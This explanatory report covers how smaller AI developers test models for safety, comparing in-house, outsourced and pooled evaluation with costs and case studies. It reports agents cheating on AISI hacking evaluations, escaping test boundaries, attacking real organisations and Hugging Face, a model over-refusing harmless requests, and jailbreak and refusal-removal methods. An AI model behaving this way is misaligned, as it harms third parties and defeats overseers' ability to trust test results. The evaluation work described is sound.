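# How smaller AI developers source safety evaluation: in-house, outsourced or pooled

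## What has to be tested, and three ways to get it done

Safety evaluation is the testing of an AI model, or a product built on one, for dangerous abilities, harmful tendencies or weak safeguards. Much of it happens before release, when a bad result can still change what the developer ships. The largest AI companies have specialist teams for this work. A smaller developer is an organisation that trains, adapts or releases AI models but cannot staff a specialist team for each serious risk. It could be a start-up, a university consortium, or a bank that retrains a downloaded model on its own documents. "Smaller" here refers to people, money and computing time, not to the size thresholds in the law. A smaller developer can test its model in-house, hand the testing to an outside body, or pool it with others.

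Project Apertus, led by two Swiss technical universities and the Swiss national supercomputing centre, faced that choice in 2026. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes two language models that the project was about to publish as open-weight models, meaning that anyone can download the trained parameters and run them. Nobody can recall such a model after release, so the team first had to find out whether the models could help someone make a chemical weapon at home or break into a company's network, and whether they would go along with a user who holds a dangerous belief about medicine. The team also had to find out how easily a user could get round a refusal, and what the models could be used for once somebody had removed the refusals altogether.

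The Apertus project had enough computing power, with about nine million processor-hours on a national supercomputer, but its capacity for testing was more limited. The team ran out of time to add one planned benchmark, and it gave outside specialists early access to the model so they could test whether it would help with weapons or network attacks.

### Abilities, tendencies and safeguards

A test for dangerous abilities measures what harm a model could help with. In the weapons test, Apertus staff assumed a moderately skilled attacker and tried to get usable instructions. With refusals removed, the models produced realistic-looking recipes, but none contained enough information to build the weapon at home or went beyond what was already on the web.

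Harmful tendencies are about how a model behaves when nobody is forcing it. The Apertus testers asked the model health questions that assumed a harmful claim was true, and checked whether it objected. It did so consistently in English, German, French and Italian, but not in Serbian, which the team had picked as a language with little training data.

A safeguard test is an attempt to get a model to do what its protections should prevent. On HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests, plain requests to the smaller Apertus model succeeded 1.3% of the time, compared with 31.5% for jailbreaks, prompts that people write to get around refusals.

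*Safe for Whom?* (2025) sorts evaluations into only two kinds, abilities and tendencies, and counts jailbreak tests under the first. Separating jailbreak tests from ability tests is useful for a developer that publishes its weights, because one result can suggest danger while the other suggests safety. Nearly a third of the jailbreaks worked on Apertus, but Xu and colleagues rest their case mainly on what the models cannot do, arguing that a jailbroken model that knows little about weapons poses little danger. The same jailbreak rate would be a serious finding for a much more capable model. Thinking Machines, the company behind the open-weight Inkling models, took a similar approach. *A Safe Path to Open Weights* describes how the company's staff retrained copies of the models to comply with harmful requests, then tested those copies on weapons and hacking tasks, because they considered a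 refusal that any user can train away to be no lasting protection.

### From a risk to a release decision

An evaluation starts with choosing a risk and writing a threat model, which describes who would cause what harm and how an AI model would help. The Apertus team assumed an attacker working at home, so it left out biological and nuclear weapons, which need equipment or materials that such a person could hardly get. Some participants at the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) wanted developers to supply a baseline threat model and outside evaluators to challenge or extend it. That seems workable for a small developer, which at least knows who its users are. It can also use public lists of risks, as Apertus did when it checked its coverage against one from the US standards agency NIST and one from the industry consortium MLCommons.

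The next step is to design the test, which consists of a set of questions or tasks and a rule for scoring the answers. Testers then carry out elicitation, the technical work of bringing out the most a model can do, so that the test does not understate its abilities. This may involve better prompts, tools, further training, or the removal of refusals. A developer that skimps on elicitation gets a falsely comforting result. Even thorough elicitation can miss a model's worst behaviour. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), the worst behaviour that testers find is typically only a lower bound on the worst the model could do.

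Running the test takes computing time and access to the model. Grading turns the model's answers into scores, and for large test sets the grader is often another model. A small budget can affect this step. On a benchmark that measures how often a model invents facts, the Apertus team used a judge model with 27 billion parameters instead of the original benchmark's 405 billion. A cross-check with a third judge changed the rates by at most two points, but the team could not compare its scores with the official leaderboard.

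Developers have to interpret test scores to judge risk, because a success rate on hacking exercises does not by itself show whether a criminal would gain much from the model. Apertus and Thinking Machines both compared their models with other open-weight models and considered whether their own release would add to the risk from what people can already download. This comparison takes few resources and is reasonable for a model behind the frontier. It is also lenient, because a dangerous model can pass if models already released pose the same danger.

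In the last stage, the developer decides whether to release the model, hold it back, or fix something and test again. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* describes this cycle of tests and fixes as a normal part of preparing for a release. At Apertus, the safety and security lead made a recommendation on each candidate model, and a single risk that was both likely and severe could block the model.

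### Developing a test and conducting it

One organisation does not have to do all of this. In *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues (2025) distinguish between developing a test, conducting it and interpreting the results. Besides writing questions, development can include setting out the threat model, the elicitation method, the scoring criteria and the scaffolding, which is the software around a model that lets it use tools and work through a task in steps. Conducting the test means applying all this to a particular model. The paper is written for governments deciding which tests their own institutes should build, so its advice on who should do what does not transfer directly to smaller developers. The distinction still applies to them, because a developer with no virologist can conduct a test that virologists developed.

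Developing a test is easier to separate from running it for some tests than for others. Thurnherr and colleagues note that an evaluator may need to know a good deal about how a test was developed to interpret its results correctly. Manual elicitation involves trial and error on one model, so the people developing the method can need as much access to that model as the people running the test. If the model's weights will be open and users will be able to retrain it for harmful purposes, the people developing the test must also be able to retrain it. A small developer can therefore use an existing fixed set of questions fairly easily, but good elicitation for its own model is harder to get without giving outsiders access.

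Official guidance follows a similar division. The best-practice document from NAAIMES (2026), an international network of state AI institutes, does not cover building an evaluation, interpreting the results or testing safeguards. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) reviews records of the network's joint testing exercises, in which different participants sometimes handled different stages. In one exercise in 2025, Kenyan researchers built new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, while Singapore and the United Kingdom led the testing; the records do not show the Kenyan researchers running models. Elsewhere in the exercises, a participant ran tests that others had designed.

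A developer can also outsource interpretation alone. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) discusses one such review, in which outsiders examined Google DeepMind's argument that a model was unable to scheme, or work covertly against its developer. Buck, who works at Redwood Research and writes on the forum LessWrong, calls this work evidence analysis and distinguishes it from generating facts. Buck suspects that the two require quite different skills, and that outsiders should generate only a small share of the facts needed for a risk assessment.

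That may be right for a company with DeepMind's staff. A small developer can easily be in the opposite position, able to judge a clear report on hacking but not to produce one. The Apertus cyber test went roughly that way. Orange Cyberdefense Switzerland, a security firm, tested the models and reported that they were of limited use to attackers, and less useful than other common open-weight models. The Apertus safety team then judged that nothing in the report should stop the release.

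Developers can also divide the work by risk. Thinking Machines ran its own tests across a broad range of harms and gave four outside organisations early access to test separate areas. Scale AI covered general misuse, Handshake AI covered the treatment of vulnerable users, FAR.AI covered weapons and hacking, and Apollo Research covered signs that a model might escape its developer's control. Thinking Machines made the release decision itself. It gives no staff or budget figures, so it is hard to tell how small a developer could be and still work this way.

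### In-house, outsourced, pooled

In-house testing means the developer's own staff choose, run and interpret the tests, even if others wrote the tools. Outsourced testing means an outside body runs and interprets the tests under an agreement with one developer. The outside body reports what the results show about the model, but the developer still decides whether to release it. Pooled testing means several developers, or the public through a state body, share the cost of tests, facilities or results.

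These labels fit single evaluations better than whole organisations, as the Apertus case suggests, and even then some arrangements sit awkwardly.

A developer whose own staff run a free public test suite such as HarmBench is testing in-house, although this could arguably be called pooled because somebody else paid to develop the suite and hundreds of developers may use it. The developer chooses the suite, runs it and interprets the results alone, with nobody else to catch a misreading. A free suite may also be the wrong one for the developer's product. *Context-Aware Pre-Deployment Evaluation of AI Systems* (2026) reports a test of six models for use in Nigerian financial technology, which cost less than $2.50 in total for access to the models. One model, GPT-4o mini, wrongly flagged 81.8% of legitimate messages from Nigerian banks. General suites like HarmBench contain no such messages,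 so they would not have revealed the problem. The toolkit is now public, and a small firm in Lagos could run it in-house for a few dollars, though that figure excludes the labour of building it.

Testing by a state institute is pooled if the public pays for it, even when the institute is testing only one developer's model, and outsourced if the institute bills the developer. Two Swiss state bodies got early access to the Apertus models: Spiez Laboratory for weapons risks and the Cyber-Defence Campus for overall risk. Xu and colleagues mention no fee; if there was none, this part of the testing was pooled. A private evaluator that sells one test to ten developers spreads the cost of building it, but this is still outsourcing because each developer has its own agreement and gets its own results.

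The hardest case is a developer that adapts another company's model and relies on that company's published tests, which cover only the original model. If the developer has built a product around the model without changing it, the results still hold for the model, and only the product is untested. If the developer has retrained the model, nobody has evaluated the version it is about to release. Relying on the old tests is then a guess that retraining changed nothing important, and doesn't count as pooling or either of the other two arrangements.

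### Adapting someone else's model

There is good evidence against that guess. Developers usually adapt a model by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples from the new field. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) cites several earlier studies in which fine-tuning on as few as 100 harmless examples severely weakened a model's safety. Filtering the training data for toxic content doesn't help, because these examples contain none. *Beyond Token-Level Guidance* (2026) cites similar losses across several model families and in models adapted to medicine, finance and law, where many small developers work. One explanation it cites is that safety training often affects mainly the first few words of an answer, so a little further training can undo it.

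Late training can change a model's behaviour greatly, and it made the smaller Apertus model more cautious. On a test made up largely of harmless requests that look suspicious, the model refused 3.6% after the first stage of fine-tuning and 81.5% after the alignment stages, in which developers train a model towards the conduct they want. The Apertus team could see this change because it tested the model after every stage.

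A developer that trains its own model has to work out from scratch what the model can do, so it needs all three kinds of test. It also has the training data, the intermediate versions and full freedom to experiment. A developer that adapts an existing model has less to test. Most of the model's abilities come from the original training, so the original developer's ability tests, if done carefully, remain useful unless the new training data add dangerous knowledge. Tests run with the model's refusals removed are especially useful. The adapter must still test the safeguards and tendencies again. A sensible minimum is to run the same tests before and after fine-tuning and compare the results.

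How much safety evaluation a developer inherits when it adapts an existing model depends on the original developer, and it is often not much. In *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) checked 37 families of open-weight models released between the start of 2025 and April 2026 for four evaluation practices they consider proportionate to the risks of open weights. One family met all four, and most met none. Models adapted from these families inherit the gap. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) searched a public hub for fine-tuned models to test and found about 2,700 tagged derivatives of just four small open models. Organisations can adopt such versions without repeating the original safety training.

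Firms that deploy tools built by others also need to test them in their own setting, but *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) notes that they rarely have the information from the developer that such tests require. They may have better test material, though. The makers of Aila, an AI tool that helps teachers plan lessons, already had a collection of lessons that curriculum experts had checked for sensitive content. *Building Effective Safety Guardrails in AI Education Tools* (2025) describes how, before launch, they ran their automated moderator over those lessons and adjusted it until its judgments matched the experts'.

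## Building the tests in-house

The makers of Aila could tune their moderator before launch because they already had lessons that curriculum experts had checked. Few small teams start with such good material. To test a model itself, a developer needs people who understand the risk, a set of tasks, a safe place to run them, computing time and a way to grade the answers. Some of this is a fixed cost of building or rebuilding a test, and the rest recurs with every release.

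### What a team has to assemble

People who understand the risk are the hardest resource to find. The *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a safety policy template from the independent American evaluator METR, requires a testing team to have members with a relevant doctorate or similar research record, experience designing respected tests for that risk, or three years' work in the field. A developer worried about hacking, weapons and manipulation may need a different person for each.

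Contreras (2026), in *Policy-Grounded Safety Evaluation of 20 Large Language Models*, writes that most AI development teams have no dedicated safety expertise. Contreras is presenting a product for such teams and so has an interest in the claim, but others describe the same shortage. Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, interviewed ten people from model developers, and one at a non-profit named a lack of research staff as a barrier to testing. The cost of bringing in expertise is easiest to estimate for security testing. Bowley, a commentator, estimates in *AI “Watershed Moment” or expensive pen tester?* that a client in the UK pays $125 to $190 an hour for an experienced tester, which is $200,000 to $304,000 for a 1,600-hour year. An employee would probably cost less per hour.

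In October 2024, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, described several kinds of test in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*. Question sets can be graded automatically. Agent tasks give the model tools and a goal, such as finding a string of text hidden on a target computer. In expert red teaming, specialists try to get harmful help from the model or break its safeguards. Uplift studies compare how well people do a task with the model and with ordinary tools such as web search. AISI considers uplift studies too slow to run for every risk, and it warns against making strong claims based on automated tests alone. A small team will mostly have to rely on question sets and agent tasks, so it should make weaker claims about its results.

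Software can now write some of the test questions. Aymara AI, the product that Contreras describes, takes a policy in plain language, such as a ban on medical advice without a disclaimer, then generates prompts designed to make a model break it and grades the answers. Contreras tried 25 prompts for each of ten policies on 20 commercial models. The models' average scores ranged from 86.2% safe to 52.4%, and the average on privacy and impersonation was 24.3%. Twenty-five prompts are enough to expose a failure that common but can easily miss a rare one, because a model that breaks a policy once in a hundred prompts has a 78% chance of passing all 25.

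Agents need a contained test environment, unlike question sets, because they can run commands and reach other computers. *V³AST-Bench* (2026), a safety test for coding agents, starts each run in a fresh container, a walled-off software environment, with outbound network access. Internet access is tolerable for many coding tasks but a bad idea for hacking tests. In 2026, during a routine hacking test at AISI, agents took sustained action against real people and organisations, and the institute later investigated why one model, Mythos 5, had pursued an attack through the software supply chain. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reports another case, in which OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, during safety testing. A smaller developer's model is usually less capable than these, which lowers the danger, but its containment is also likely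 to be weaker.

The grader also needs checking. An agent that did nothing passed 38% of the airline tasks in the first version of one customer-service benchmark, according to Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026). AISI has experts write the marking guide, has a model grade against it, and calibrates the model's marks against those of human experts. Even a correct mark can mislead if the agent cheated to reach the goal. In July 2026 AISI reported cheating in all of its hacking evaluations, so someone has to read the transcripts. The cost of grading also depends on the model used. Grading PaperBench, in which an agent tries to replicate published AI research, costs $66 per paper with the small model o3-mini and about $830 with the larger o1.

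### The cost of building a test

AISI's hardest hacking test shows that the price of running a test is a poor guide to the price of building one. The test, Zero Energy, is a simulated company network with separate corporate, management and research sections, and the model has to gain administrative control of the research section. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the median run by OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that the model succeeded in all twelve attempts, so the twelve runs probably cost around $2,000 in tokens, the units of text for which model providers charge.

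The network took five months to design, build and secure, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test*. The security company SpecterOps helped AISI build it, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre helped review its architecture. One specialist working full time for those five months would work about 800 hours, which would cost $100,000 to $152,000 at Bowley's rates, as much as 600 to 900 median runs. The actual cost was probably higher, since three organisations took part.

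Even so, a misconfigured router let the models fake connections from inside the network and reach protected services without first breaking into the outer machines, which made the test easier than AISI had intended. A small team with no outside reviewer will probably make similar mistakes and find fewer of them.

Tests also become too easy as models improve. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve Zero Energy, but GPT-6.2 Astra solved it the first time AISI used the test. By May 2026, a version of Anthropic's Mythos Preview had already completed both of AISI's earlier networks, "The Last Ones" and "Cooling Tower". A developer at the frontier then has to pay for a harder test. A developer further back can keep using the old test for longer, because a network its model can't complete still gives useful information. The older GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, failed every attempt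 at Zero Energy.

New test material can be expensive. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios about a request for a harder version of a popular hacking benchmark, in which models would have to find and exploit serious unpublished flaws. Canal said that doing this responsibly would mean buying such flaws on the exploit market, where one can cost $50,000 to $100,000 and the Russian and North Korean governments bid up prices. Ten flaws would cost $500,000 to $1 million, not including the work of writing the tasks. One large AI company told Canal that its model could find new flaws by itself on the open internet. A small developer testing a weaker model would have to pay for access to a stronger one to try that.

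Cheaper test material gives weaker evidence. The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking* describes tests by Booz Allen, an American consultancy, in which every model scored near the maximum against a flaw the testers had planted. All nine frontier models scored zero against a genuine unseen flaw in a large software library. Scores on recent flaws fall between the two. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 100% on the public benchmark ExploitBench. The same model scored 39% on a version rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months, according to noze's company blog post *GPT-6 Astra*. Rebuilding a test every few months from newly disclosed flaws avoids buying from the exploit market but turns part of the fixed cost into a recurring one.

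Human comparisons add to the fixed cost. A score is hard to interpret without knowing how a person would do on the same task, and finding out means paying experts. AISI estimates that "The Last Ones" would take a human expert about 20 hours, which would cost $2,500 to $3,800 per attempt at Bowley's rates. The human baseline for RE-Bench, METR's test of AI research skills, involved 71 expert attempts of up to eight hours each, or at most 568 hours in total. Large organisations ran these studies, but a small developer would pay the same experts the same rates. It can avoid the expense by choosing tests whose makers have published human results.

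### The cost of running it on each release

Running costs depend mostly on how long the model works at each task. The Nigerian financial test was cheap because each item was a short message with a short answer. An agent may take dozens of steps on one task, each with at least one call to the model. *EarlyEval* (2026) reports that a single pass of SWE-bench Verified, a well-known set of programming problems, costs several hundred dollars and that a development cycle can involve dozens of passes. The cost of hacking runs varies more widely. According to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*, a run of 100 million tokens on AISI's simulated networks cost the institute about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 or 4.6 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

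| Test | What one evaluation covers | Cost | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI's earlier simulated networks | One run of 100 million tokens | $1.19 to about $85 | The Decoder |
| Zero Energy | One median run | $168 (GPT-6.2 Astra) or $429 (GPT-6 Astra) | Help Net Security |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | One agent on 50 programming problems | $4 to $1,600 | Hugging Face |
| GAIA | One agent on a set of general assistant tasks | $7.80 to $2,829 | Hugging Face |
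| MLE-Bench | One agent in 75 machine-learning contests | About $5,500 | Hugging Face |
| PaperBench | One agent replicating 20 research papers | About $9,500 | Hugging Face |

Much of the spread in cost within a row comes from the model's price per token and the scaffold around it. Spending more does not reliably improve the result. On a web-browsing benchmark, one combination of model and scaffold cost $1,577 and got 40% of the tasks right, while another got 42% for $171. A developer testing its own model cannot switch to a cheaper one, but it can compare scaffolds on a few tasks before paying for a full run. If it hosts the model itself, it pays for processor time instead of tokens.

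Safety tests need repeat runs, which multiply the cost. Mythos Preview completed Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts. At that rate, a single run has a 70% chance of failing, and a tester who stopped there might conclude that the model could not complete the test. It takes nine runs to bring the chance of seeing only failures below 5%. At $85 each, nine runs cost $765, which many small developers could afford, but nine runs of PaperBench would cost more than $85,000.

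V³AST-Bench shows what a more careful design costs. Each of its 212 tasks has a twin that checks whether the agent can do the underlying work. Testers score an agent's safety on a task only if it passes the twin in all four runs, since an agent too weak to do the work would otherwise look safe. Running both versions of every task four times takes 1,696 runs for each combination of model and scaffold. At the basic spending limit of $1.50 a run, the bill could reach about $2,500, and more where a task has several turns.

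A low spending limit saves money but can hide what a model can do. In 2026 AISI reported that raising the compute limit changed both the measured capability and the difficulty of the tasks that agents could solve. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) used an inexpensive check, which capped the cost of each run and then calculated what the success rate would have been at every lower cap. If the rate is still climbing at the limit, the test has understated the model's ability. Under METR's template, testers should let agents continue until performance levels off or the cost matches what a skilled human would charge for the task. For The Last Ones, that could mean spending the $2,500 to $3,800 of an expert attempt, compared with the $85 that AISI paid for a run with Opus.

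Developers can shorten some benchmarks with little loss of accuracy. Researchers have cut one large question-and-answer benchmark from 14,000 items to 100 with an error of about 2%, and Hugging Face reports that a broader suite ranked models nearly the same with a hundredth or less of the computing. For agent tasks, the reduction is at most about 3.5-fold. These methods preserve average scores or rankings, which makes them suitable for a quick check after each training stage. They are less suitable for finding a rare dangerous answer, because they may leave out the item that would have exposed it.

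### What free materials replace

A small team no longer has to write much software. Inspect, which AISI released in 2024, handles prompts, tools for agents, multi-turn conversations and grading by another model. *Beyond Success Rate* used it to run experiments and track spending. Inspect Evals adds dozens of ready-made tests, and a sandboxing toolkit helps teams run agents safely. AISI has also released Inspect Scout and Transect, which help people work through long transcripts, and optstop, which keeps testing where results are uncertain and stops where they are precise enough. In June 2026, AISI published parts of its own research software as an Engineering Playbook.

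None of this establishes who might misuse a developer's model or whether a given score is alarming. A developer using free software still needs computers to run it and someone to keep the containers secure. Unlike the answers to private tasks, the answers to public ones may also have entered the model's training data. A developer with money but no engineers to spare can rent a test network without necessarily outsourcing the testing. SpecterOps' *Cyber Ranges for AI* advertises dozens of ready-made scenarios with managed hosting.

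METR's template does a similar job for the written policy. It is in the public domain, so anyone may copy it. It contains ready wording on choosing risks, giving testers enough time and access, eliciting a model's abilities and deciding whether a risk is acceptable. It also lists public tests for each main risk, including Cybench for hacking and the Virology Capabilities Test for biology.

METR left blank the parts of the template that require judgement, such as the danger level for harmful manipulation, the forecast of when a developer's models will become more dangerous, and the reasons for testing at particular moments. It also notes that benchmark scores don't map clearly to real-world harm. For biology, the template draws on decisions by several large companies, which had concluded as a precaution that some of their models might give dangerous help with weapons. It treats any model with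 similar scores on the same kinds of tests as having reached that level. A small developer can make this comparison without a virologist, provided it has drawn out its own model's abilities about as well as those companies did.

Small developers would be unwise to copy some of the wording. METR wrote the template for a hypothetical frontier developer. For a model at that biological danger level, it commits the developer to verifying that thousands of hours of attacks cannot produce a universal jailbreak, a single method that defeats the safeguards in all cases. A ten-person company that copied this commitment would be promising work it could not do, although few such companies will have a model that dangerous.

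### Speed, access and learning

A team that owns its tests can run them on the day a training run ends. In AISI's 2024 scheme, light automated tests take a few days, or one to two weeks with quality checks and reporting, while the deepest assessments take several weeks. Outside testers often have less time than that. Some told Axios that they now get days with a model instead of weeks, and researchers often share one connection with a cap on use. Those complaints concern the largest companies' models, but a small developer could easily create the same conditions if it has too few processors to share with outside testers.

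In-house staff can also test a model while it is still changing. METR's template suggests light tests at each doubling of effective computing power, after each stage of later training, and before the model gets new tools. Testing during development is how Apertus found that its model had begun refusing harmless requests. It can save considerable work, since a fault that appears at one stage is easier to trace than one first found in the finished model.

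Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the evaluator Apollo Research, makes the stronger claim that a check just before release comes too late, because a clever misaligned model will do harm during training or internal tests. For most smaller developers this is a distant worry, and tracing faults is the better reason to test early. But frequent tests have to be cheap. Pythia, a family of small open models, includes 154 saved versions of each model, and researchers who studied evaluation costs noted that testing so many versions could cost more than the original training.

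Staff who run the tests also learn what to fix. A developer might learn from an outside report that its model gives bad medical advice in Serbian, but someone who has read the failed answers will have a better idea of what training data to add. However, the team may gradually tune the model to the test. Amin Karbasi, Cisco's chief AI scientist, told Axios that when everyone scores 95% on a benchmark, companies may be training on it. AISI keeps its elicitation tasks separate from those it uses for the final measurement, and a developer can do the same with the tasks it uses for repairs, though splitting a set of only 50 tasks leaves few for each purpose.

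Cisco built an internal benchmark for its new open-source security models because it had no better way to measure them. Cisco is a large company, but many small developers also have a specialised model that no public test fits. They know their product and its users better than any outsider does, and for ordinary harms such as bad advice or wrongly blocked messages, I expect that knowledge to matter more than experience in testing.

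### Weak elicitation and grading one's own work

A small team's most likely technical failure is weak elicitation, because drawing out a model's full abilities takes time and skill. Small differences in setup can reverse a result. In Booz Allen's tests, one model declined a task because it had no credentials, while a related model tuned for security work carried out the same task. A developer that had tested only the first model might have reported that its safeguards held. METR wants developers to record, among other things, whether staff spent at least a full working week eliciting complex agent abilities, but a team of five would find it hard to spare a week before a release.

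METR's template allows simpler elicitation for models that are well behind the frontier. This is reasonable where stronger models are already freely available, since an attacker would have little reason to put effort into the weaker one. It is less reassuring when a developer has trained its model on specialised data in chemistry or security, because a model that is behind the frontier overall can still be ahead of it in one field.

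A lack of expertise is harder to work around. A public test provides questions written by experts, but the developer still has to decide whether a middling score in virology justifies delaying a release. It can compare its model with others whose risks larger companies have assessed, or pay a specialist to spend a few days reading the results. Both options are much cheaper than hiring a permanent expert, but they won't help with a threat that nobody on the team has thought of.

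In-house testers have a conflict of interest, because they choose the tests, how much effort to put into elicitation and when to stop, and their employer usually wants to release the model. Even an honest team will get results that are too favourable if it investigates every alarming score and accepts every reassuring one. It helps to define in advance which results would cross a danger threshold, as AISI aims to do, and to publish the methods and transcripts. Outside evaluators have conflicts too. The former METR researcher Lawrence Chan told Axios that evaluators who rely on voluntary access have to stay on good terms with the company.

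Developers' reports on their own models seldom give enough detail for a reader to check them. Reuel and colleagues examined 186 reports that developers published with their models and 248 later sources, most of them from third parties. They scored each from 0 to 3 on how much detail it gave about social impacts such as bias, privacy and environmental cost. Developers' reports averaged 0.77 and third-party evaluations 2.64. The comparison favours third parties, because a third-party study exists only if somebody has done an evaluation, whereas a model release counts even if its developer reported none. The scores also measure detail rather than accuracy, and they don't cover dangerous abilities.

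### What smaller developers disclose

Most published comparisons cover companies that train large models from scratch, so they apply only indirectly to start-ups and university groups. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, compared eight companies with the EU Code of Practice in the winter 2025 edition of its AI Safety Index. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had described elicitation methods such as tools, scaffolds and repeated attempts. The index listed "Not Mentioned" for DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, Meta and xAI. Meta and xAI are well funded, so a lack of money can't explain all of the omissions.

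A developer's models may have been tested even if it has published nothing about it. In a Future of Life Institute survey, Z.ai said that a Chinese state research academy had evaluated its models for general safety issues. It also said that the most access it had given outsiders was to a version without safety training. The institute found no mention of outside testing of DeepSeek's or Alibaba Cloud's models.

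The results had not improved by July 2026. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral all received an F for risk assessment, while the three leading companies received a C+. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud received a C- for current harms. Mistral, which had not been graded in the winter edition, received an F in that category as well.

How Cohere, a Canadian developer, ranks against other companies depends on which documents are assessed. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' published policies on catastrophic risk against 65 criteria. Cohere came last with 8%, against a median of 18% and a best score of 34% for Anthropic. On Reuel and colleagues' measure of social-impact reporting, however, Cohere averaged 1.0, ahead of DeepSeek (0.77), OpenAI (0.74), Anthropic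 (0.51), Mistral (0.32) and Z.ai (0.29). One of their interviewees said that businesses focus on toxic output because they fear for their reputations, which may partly explain why a company can report more on everyday harms than on catastrophic ones.

Stelling and colleagues scored written commitments, and a company may do more or less than its policy promises. They also found that a company that matched its best peer on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median. A small developer can therefore find useful wording in other companies' policies as well as in METR's template.

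A developer's size does not reliably predict how open it is about its testing. The Apertus project published its jailbreak rates, its failure in Serbian and the limits of its cheaper grader, while several far richer companies have disclosed less about their own methods. What a developer expects to gain from testing may matter more than its size. An employee of one for-profit developer told Reuel and colleagues that evaluations often run only if they help a product gain customers, affect business results directly or satisfy a regulator.

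## Contracting the testing out

A small developer may pay an outside body to test its model because customers may not trust the developer's own results, and because its staff cannot know every field in which the model might do harm. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers, outside assessors confirm its members' own tests by repeating them or reviewing the methods, test the same safety claims with different methods, and supply expertise or staff time that the members lack. Much of the Forum's advice is about checking existing work, because its members already have large testing teams. A small developer often has done little testing for an outsider to confirm and is mainly buying expertise.

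### From scope to report

A company with twelve staff might retrain an open-weight model on chemistry papers and want to know, before release, whether the model would help someone make a weapon. The company and an outside tester first agree on a scope: the risk to test for, the version of the model, the methods the tester may use, and the results that should worry them.

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes the kinds of work OpenAI commissions. Some outside laboratories run evaluations of their own design, while other outsiders review OpenAI's methods. Subject specialists also try the model on tasks from their own field and answer a survey. In one such exercise, OpenAI gave experts a model that did not refuse requests, to use on biological scenarios they had devised. The experts then scored how much the model would help an expert like them compared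 with a novice. The chemistry company could copy that exercise with two or three chemists, because it requires knowledge of the field and almost no software.

A review of methods can be cheaper still, since the reviewers work from documents. Before releasing its open-weight gpt-oss models, OpenAI trained copies to be as dangerous as possible, to see what an attacker could achieve. It asked outsiders to review this work instead of repeating it, because few organisations outside the major AI companies had the necessary equipment and skill. The review took several weeks and changed the final procedure. The Frontier Model Forum considers such reviews most useful while the design can still change, and thinks limited checks may be enough for models far from a danger threshold. A small developer could have a specialist check its test plan before it spends anything on computing, but this will not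 catch faults that appear only when the tests run.

Cost will push a small client towards a narrow scope. This limits variation in the result, because each step from testing a model to testing a whole product, and then several agents together, adds sources of variation, as Anka Reuel of Stanford told NPR. But a narrow scope can leave out whatever would have caused trouble. In November 2026, OpenAI announced a programme of embedded assessments, in which outside assessors work inside the company. The blogger thezvi writes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that METR's first assessment covers a single large training run, which is less than METR had proposed. Within that run, METR sets its own priorities. The chemistry company could offer its assessor the same freedom at no cost, and the report should list what the test left out.

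The next step is the confidentiality agreement. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier AI Auditing* that developers usually grant deeper access under individual contracts whose terms the public rarely sees. The excerpts that OpenAI has published from its own contracts are therefore useful as model wording. They make everything the tester produces for OpenAI confidential, along with the terms of the contract. One excerpt ends the duty of confidence after two years, except for trade secrets. The tester also needs OpenAI's written approval before publishing. A small developer can get ordinary confidentiality from almost any commercial tester, since security firms routinely sign such agreements. A veto over publication will be harder to get from a research group that tests models in order to publish.

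The tester then needs access to the model. By default, OpenAI provides the version it intends to release. For some tests, it has also provided early versions, versions with fewer safeguards and the model's written reasoning, and has agreed not to retain the testers' data. The chemistry company can match most of this with little effort by handing over the weights, which would let the tester remove refusals and retrain the model as an attacker might. But a company whose product runs on another firm's hosted model cannot provide a version without refusals unless that firm agrees.

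Deeper access makes the tester's own security important. OpenAI (2026) reported in August that its models had acted beyond the intended boundaries of hacking tests at two outside testers. It attributed this to the test configurations and controls and to the models' growing abilities. METR (2026) disclosed that in March attackers had stolen a key that gave access to public models, though its investigation concluded that they obtained nothing sensitive. The Frontier Model Forum wants assessors to show, before they receive anything, that they can protect it. A company of twelve people can hardly audit a tester's security, but it can ask for a written description, and the contract can state who is responsible for containing the model during the tests and who is liable if containment fails.

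How long a test takes depends on the question. METR's pilot assessment of risks from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had a one-month window, according to its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). In OpenAI's embedded programme, the research group Transluce has six weeks, and Apollo Research has a team of six for four months. Testing one small model for one risk should take much less, perhaps two specialists for two weeks.

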